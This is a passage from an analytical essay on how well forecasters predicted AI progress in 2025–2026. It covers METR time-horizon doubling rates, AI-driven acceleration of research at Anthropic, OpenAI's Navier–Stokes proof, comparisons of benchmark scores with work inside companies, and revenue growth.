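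METR's estimates of the slope have changed. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. By the spring of 2026, METR's fitted doubling times were about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023, as Poleg reports on the website Old/New. In November, Kinniment and colleagues gave 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The whole-record figure falls slowly because old models stay in the data, so a forecaster who uses it after the pace changes will lag behind the actual trend for years.

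Growth in Epoch AI's capabilities index sped up by a similar factor in April 2024, which is evidence that the change is real. The two measures cover some of the same models but use different tests and methods.

Forecasters took a long time to be confident of this, probably because the two trends are hard to tell apart at first. If two lines start together, one doubling every 7 months and the other every 3.6, they differ by a factor of two only after about seven months. A single model's horizon can easily be off by that much, so forecasters needed several models over a year or so to tell the slopes apart. By then the horizon had followed the faster line well past their predictions. In early 2025, Todd often forecast something between the two trends, which was reasonable on the evidence he had.

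No one can tell from the graph when the growth will end, either. METR rejects an S-shaped curve for its data because it has seen no slowing so far. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the measurements would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Cotra's forecast and METR's new tasks

Cotra came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey and has followed AI trends for years. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra explains the January 2026 median forecast of 24 hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra added a few hours because growth might have been faster recently. Todd had made the same compromise a year earlier. Within weeks, the measurement for Opus 4.6 made Cotra's forecast look far too low.

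That measurement, about 12 hours, was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's set had only 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. So few long tasks remained unsolved that a model twice as capable would have scored almost the same.

Cotra's new guess of more than 100 hours therefore depended on an unreliable starting value as well as on fast growth. Starting from 12 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives 82 hours after ten more months, and a doubling time of seven months gives 32. Reaching 100 hours would take a doubling time of about 3.3 months. But depending on where the true starting value lay within the confidence interval, the 3.6-month trend gives anywhere from 36 to about 450 hours. Cotra also relied on other evidence, such as AI agents that had written a web browser and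 a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months.

METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is about a quarter of Cotra's revised guess and much closer to her January median. But Kinniment and colleagues measured it on new tasks, so it can't show which of the two forecasts was better. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended.

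Combining the old figure of 12 hours in February with the new figure of 27 hours in November would give only 1.2 doublings in nine months, or a doubling time of nearly eight months. METR's estimate is less than half that. The simplest explanation is that a given model gets a shorter horizon on the new tasks than it would on a longer version of the old set, though the 12-hour figure may also have been too high.

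Two tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's usual tasks. An AI agent can write its own tests for such a task and keep correcting its program until it passes them. He thinks the horizon on typical work inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. If METR's new task set has a different mix of these kinds of work, the measured horizon will change even for the same models.

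Another comparison gives an even larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts ECI scores into an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work.

It is also harder to establish how long people take on long tasks. METR more often has to rely on an expert's estimate instead of timing someone, and the time depends more on the person's method. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several programmers, but a project lasting months often consists of many shorter jobs. For this reason, METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. Large software projects fall somewhere between a single problem and a collection of separate ones, and where METR draws the line affects how long a "100-hour task" is.

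Cotra's forecast may never have a clear answer, because converting one scale into the other requires models that METR has tested on both sets, and the old set no longer separates the best ones. Nguyen and Fithian had already found that equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty even within the old set. Cotra anticipated some of this in March, doubting that METR could build enough similar tasks and making the guess of 100 hours conditional on being able to measure it.

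### Forecasts that were too fast

Greenblatt erred in both directions within about a year. He thought an eight-hour horizon was plausible by August 2025 if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Opus 4.6 was the first model to pass eight hours, in February 2026, about six months later than he had thought plausible.

In August 2025 he therefore made a more cautious forecast, expecting the horizon to double every 170 days over the next two years, slower than the 135 days he had measured for 2025 so far. He suspected that the release of o3 had been a one-time bump and that growth had since returned to nearly its older rate. Applied to GPT-5's horizon, his new rate gives 4.8 hours for February 2026, just below the bottom of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. With the later 2025 releases included, the doubling time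 for the whole year was about 3.5 months.

His longer-range forecasts moved back and forth too. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. In August he lowered this to about 15%. By the spring of 2026, after models had repeatedly beaten his expectations, he had raised it to slightly under 30% in an estimate published by Redwood Research. Each revision was a sensible response to the latest models, but together they suggest that he gave too much weight to a few months of data, even though he knew the long-run trend well.

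*AI 2027* also looked too fast for a time. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The steepest *AI 2027* curve reached four hours at the end of the year, and one reader couldn't see how any model would be eight times better than GPT-5 by then. Another noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%.

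The readers were right about the dates. The SWE-bench Verified score was still 80.9% at the end of the year. In early May 2026 the 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, which was short of four hours but more than seven times GPT-5's. The curve rose too fast, but anyone who concluded from GPT-5 that such growth was far away was soon surprised by how quickly models improved.

### The acceleration that the AI Futures Project didn't expect

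In November 2026 the *AI 2027* team was surprised by how fast AI was progressing. METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was improving its models' capabilities at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

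In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had published forecasts from its model of AI progress. Even with Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The group estimated that the acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although events overall had been running behind the scenario.

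Neglect of trends probably doesn't explain this case, because the group had spent years on this question, had an explicit model of AI speeding up its own development, and had updated that model in August. The group still gave the outcome a probability not much higher than the 2.3% that superforecasters had given the Olympiad gold. The researchers changed their forecasts immediately. Kokotajlo had given fully automated AI research a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and all of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

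The size of the model's error depends on METR's estimate of the overall speed-up, which is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The same calculation puts AI's contribution at 1.2 if the true overall speed-up was 1.3, which would be a much smaller surprise, and at 2.4 if it was 3.

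The published figures come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that growth was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its growth since, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

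Other readers found METR's conclusion less surprising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that it "seems like what has been obviously happening". He may be right, but without an earlier numerical forecast it is hard to tell whether he expected it beforehand. Anthropic had said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that it had already crossed it.

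The data can also support a smaller change of slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found a good fit with a single jump when the first Mythos model appeared, followed by growth at 1.63 times the previous rate. METR had argued against a jump with no change of slope, but not against this combination. METR's time-horizon update two weeks later gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, almost the same as for 2025 alone, which suggests no further acceleration. But the update covers only public models and uses the new tasks, so it doesn't settle the matter.

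These readings lead to different forecasts for 2027. If the higher rate continues, Anthropic's models will make nearly two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate each year. If much of the recent gain was a jump, or the all-developer figure is more accurate, they will make about a year and a half's worth. As in early 2025, a few recent models are above an older trend line, and forecasters have to decide how much of the difference will last.

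## Whether trends in test scores predict research results and useful work

A forecaster who gets the slope of a trend right has predicted only a test score. People usually want to know about events, such as a machine solving a famous problem or doing a researcher's job, and predicting those requires a further assumption about how scores relate to them.

The AI Digest survey for 2025, whose respondents forecast most benchmarks fairly well, also asked whether OpenAI's models would reach the next level on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities. According to Epoch AI, the median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological or similar weapons. The models reached the next level in all three areas, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. GPT-5.2 seems to have reached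 the weapons level by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents had argued that a model was unlikely to devise a truly new threat, which was probably right, but that was only one way to reach the level.

### Forecasts for famous open problems

The largest known error of this kind was in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The table compares three forecasts, including the LEAP panel's (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

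| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 50% by about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves, or substantially assists in solving, a Millennium Prize problem | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | AI solves a major open problem | 7% by December 2027 |

The LEAP question is easier in one respect, because a human mathematician could do much of the work. A straight line between the panel's two answers reaches 50% in about 2037, roughly 17 years before the ESPAI median. The experts also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers for 2030 ranging from 10% to 50%.

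On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can, and includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

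OpenAI's own researchers were surprised by the Navier-Stokes solution the company announced. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had resolved two of them. As many as 10,000 agents worked at once for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, one of the researchers. The researchers knew the model's test scores better than any outside forecaster, but a week before the announcement they still couldn't tell from those scores whether it would solve an open problem.

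The LEAP experts had not ruled out the result. Spreading their 20% probability evenly from mid-2025 to the end of 2030 gives a 4% to 5% chance by September 2026.

### Whether any trend led to the result

A perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores, the obvious trend to watch, would not have shown when the Navier–Stokes proof would come. The test's problems resemble ones that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on, and the best score reached 94% in the same month as the proof. Epoch AI estimates a test's difficulty from models' scores on it, and no model had ever scored anything on a Millennium problem, so this method could not have estimated the difficulty of Navier–Stokes.

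Time horizons at least have a unit, expert working time, that applies to open problems. Suppose Navier–Stokes would have taken one expert ten working years, or 20,000 hours. The record 50% horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, so it would have to double 12 more times. The following table shows when it would reach 20,000 hours, with a second row in case the problem was ten times harder.

| Assumed human effort | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
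|---|---|---|
| 10 working years | August 2029 | end of 2032 |
| 100 working years | August 2030 | end of 2034 |

These dates are three to eight years late, but they are about twenty years closer than the ESPAI median. Making the problem ten times harder adds only one to two years, so the dates depend only weakly on the guess about human effort. But METR had not published its trend when the ESPAI respondents answered, and few people would have trusted a line extended to tasks thousands of times longer than any METR had tested.

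The trend line predicts too late a date partly because it uses a 50% success rate, which is the wrong standard for a discovery. OpenAI needed only one success on one of six problems. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working and the attempts were independent, 500 attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one success, and a proof checker could find it among the failures. Real attempts are far from independent, because a model tends to fail at the same task repeatedly and OpenAI's agents exchanged millions of messages. But a company that can afford thousands of agents will still get its first success long before a typical attempt succeeds. Murphy and colleagues noted a related difficulty in 2025, when they compared their panel's predictions with those of AI company leaders. They wrote that nobody knew how far work on a Millennium problem could be divided into parallel parts.

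News from mathematicians was probably better evidence than any graph. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI acknowledges that they were the first to obtain a result on the Euler equations, a related set of equations for fluids. A forecaster who knew of this work in the summer of 2026 had good reason to raise the odds for Navier–Stokes in particular.

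### The expected gap between known answers and new ideas

Todd gives two reasons for his 7%. He didn't expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and he thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having "genuinely novel insights".

The first reason may explain most of the error. Todd had forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% for 2030. Someone who expected that score in 2030, and expected AI to start solving major open problems at about the same time, would also have given a low probability for 2027. If so, Todd was wrong mainly about how fast scores would rise, and his view of the gap between scores and research results added little to the error.

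In mathematics, the gap between test scores and research results turned out to be small. FrontierMath scores approached the maximum in the same month that AI solved its first Millennium problem. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted that AI would succeed with open problems. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". One correct public prediction among so many doesn't show that Schmidt had a better method, but it does show that the idea was available to forecasters at the time.

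It was still reasonable to expect a gap between test scores and research results. Until 2026, almost all the evidence came from problems people had already solved, and a model could do well on those by recombining known techniques. Sceptics seem to have been wrong to place the gap between solved and unsolved problems. A Millennium problem has no known answer, but anyone can check a formal proof, and experts stated the problem precisely in advance, so the AI didn't have to decide which question was worth asking.

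### Naam's comparison with work inside companies

For ordinary research work, forecasts based on test scores have instead been too high. Naam converted models' ECI scores into 80% time horizons and compared them with the same models' performance on researchers' tasks at OpenAI and Google. The converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

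His larger ratio, 133 for 1 September, is an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models anywhere divided by OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which works out to about 12 minutes.

Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same month, announced that the company had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true because the intern works under human direction and the company didn't say that it succeeds 80% of the time. In more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once.

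Naam relies on a follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives some of its results. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, which puts OpenAI's internal 50% horizon at a little under three hours. That is about 14 times Naam's 80% horizon, whereas the ratio on METR's tasks is only four to six. The dates don't match exactly, but agents inside OpenAI seem to fail at many short tasks that their performance on long ones suggests they could do. The results also varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running finished models).

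### Why the two measures differ

METR uses self-contained tasks that have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer. In follow-up work, it found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole. OpenAI uses whatever tasks its researchers happened to ask for. An AI agent reads the record of each session, judges whether the session succeeded and estimates how long a person would have needed. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is unclear.

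The two measures may also be based on people who know the code to different degrees. METR's times are for contractors new to the project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers in METR's comparison. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, adjusting for this difference alone would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to between 2 and 7. Greenblatt's guess that horizons on typical company work are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks would then look about right.

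Naam's addendum answers the objections that the ECI may be a poor basis for the conversion, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he has data for, and that some tasks may be impossible. The third could matter a great deal. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours on possible tasks, with the same curve as in the earlier METR example. Suppose also that some share of requests fail whatever their length, because a file is missing or the idea was wrong.

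| Share of requests that always fail | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 hours |
| 10% | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 24 minutes |
| 19% | 4 minutes |
| 20% | none |

If 19% of requests are such requests, the 80% horizon is about 32 times shorter than if none are, even though the model is equally capable in both cases. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real share, and excluding unclear outcomes probably removes some of these requests. The comparison at 80% is still fragile, and one at 50% would be more informative.

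Naam's claim about growth is harder to answer. If the ratio stayed at 33, or five doublings, a forecaster could correct for it by adding about 18 months to every date, the time five doublings take at the current pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply, so the delay is getting longer. A constant share of impossible requests can't explain this, because the 80% horizon would still double whenever the 50% horizon did.

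This might be because researchers changed what they ask for. METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI reports that its researchers have been handing over longer and higher-level work as the agents improve. A model can get better while its success rate stays flat if its tasks get harder in ways that the estimated times don't capture. Five months is also a short period, and OpenAI's success rates rose for most task lengths earlier in the year.

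METR's assessment of Anthropic found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In Mowshowitz's summary, it also found no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. This seems to count against Naam's view, but the published part of the finding rests on ECI scores, the kind of evidence he distrusts, and Anthropic redacted most of the rest. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't repeat his comparison for the company that may be furthest ahead.

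### Tasks that need judgement

For its November update, METR also tested models on work that is difficult to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

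Developers have improved models' programming and mathematics skills largely through reinforcement learning, which requires checking each attempt quickly. They can't easily do that for a new research direction, which may take months to prove worthwhile. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures on which it found an acceleration since 2024 consist mostly of programming and mathematics, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

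However, the result on test design is a score of zero, and a zero can hide progress on any test that gives no partial credit. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on hard-to-score tasks, so a forecaster should read these results as a lag of unknown length.

Judgement could hold back research even if agents do everything else. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced in August. Suppose agents do 80% of a researcher's work ten times faster, while the other 20% takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 28% of the original time, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. A benchmark that covered only the 80% would show a tenfold gain.

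### Revenue grew faster than forecast

Revenue was one of the worst underestimates in the AI Digest survey, even though AI may do less at work than its test scores suggest. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (the current rate extended over a full year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was based on an outdated number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give $21.8 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated number therefore accounts for about two fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold when many respondents had assumed two- or threefold. Epoch AI considered whether respondents had confused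 annualised revenue with the total for the year, but found little sign of this in their explanations.

Revenue again exceeded forecasts in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario's forecast was therefore about 40% too low for revenue but, on Naam's figures, more than a hundred times too high for unaided work. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, because it requires revenue to grow about as fast in the second half of the year as in the first.

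These results fit together if customers are paying for help that still needs supervision. For example, suppose an agent completes a three-hour task 46% of the time, and a person needs 20 minutes to check the result and does the whole task by hand if it is wrong. The person then spends 117 minutes on average instead of 180, so the agent saves about an hour even though it fails more than half the time. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness because it also depends on prices and on companies' willingness to experiment. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters expected.

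### When a score can be translated into an event

To predict an event from a trend in test scores, a forecaster first needs evidence of where the event falls on the scale of scores. Earlier results provided that evidence for the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, but not for the Navier–Stokes problem. Extending past revenue is a simpler way to forecast revenue than starting from benchmarks, although forecasters still got the growth rate wrong.

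The forecaster must also know how reliable the AI has to be. The table shows the length of task a model completes at different success rates if its 50% horizon is 27 hours, METR's highest figure in November. The lengths come from the same curve as before.

| Success rate needed | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 5,500 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The first and last figures are only illustrations, because they lie far outside what METR can measure reliably. But if time horizons double every 3.6 months, models would take more than four and a half years to go from succeeding at a given task once in a hundred tries to failing once in a hundred. On the same benchmark trend, a discovery that a computer can check may come near the start of that period, while models can't be relied on for a job in which every mistake is serious until the end.

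For most jobs, the required reliability and the difference between test tasks and real ones are unknown. Companies could measure both by testing the same models on a fixed benchmark and a fixed sample of real work. If the ratio between the benchmark horizon and the real-work horizon held steady for a year or two, forecasters could convert one into the other. OpenAI's figures are a start, but the work they cover changes from month to month.
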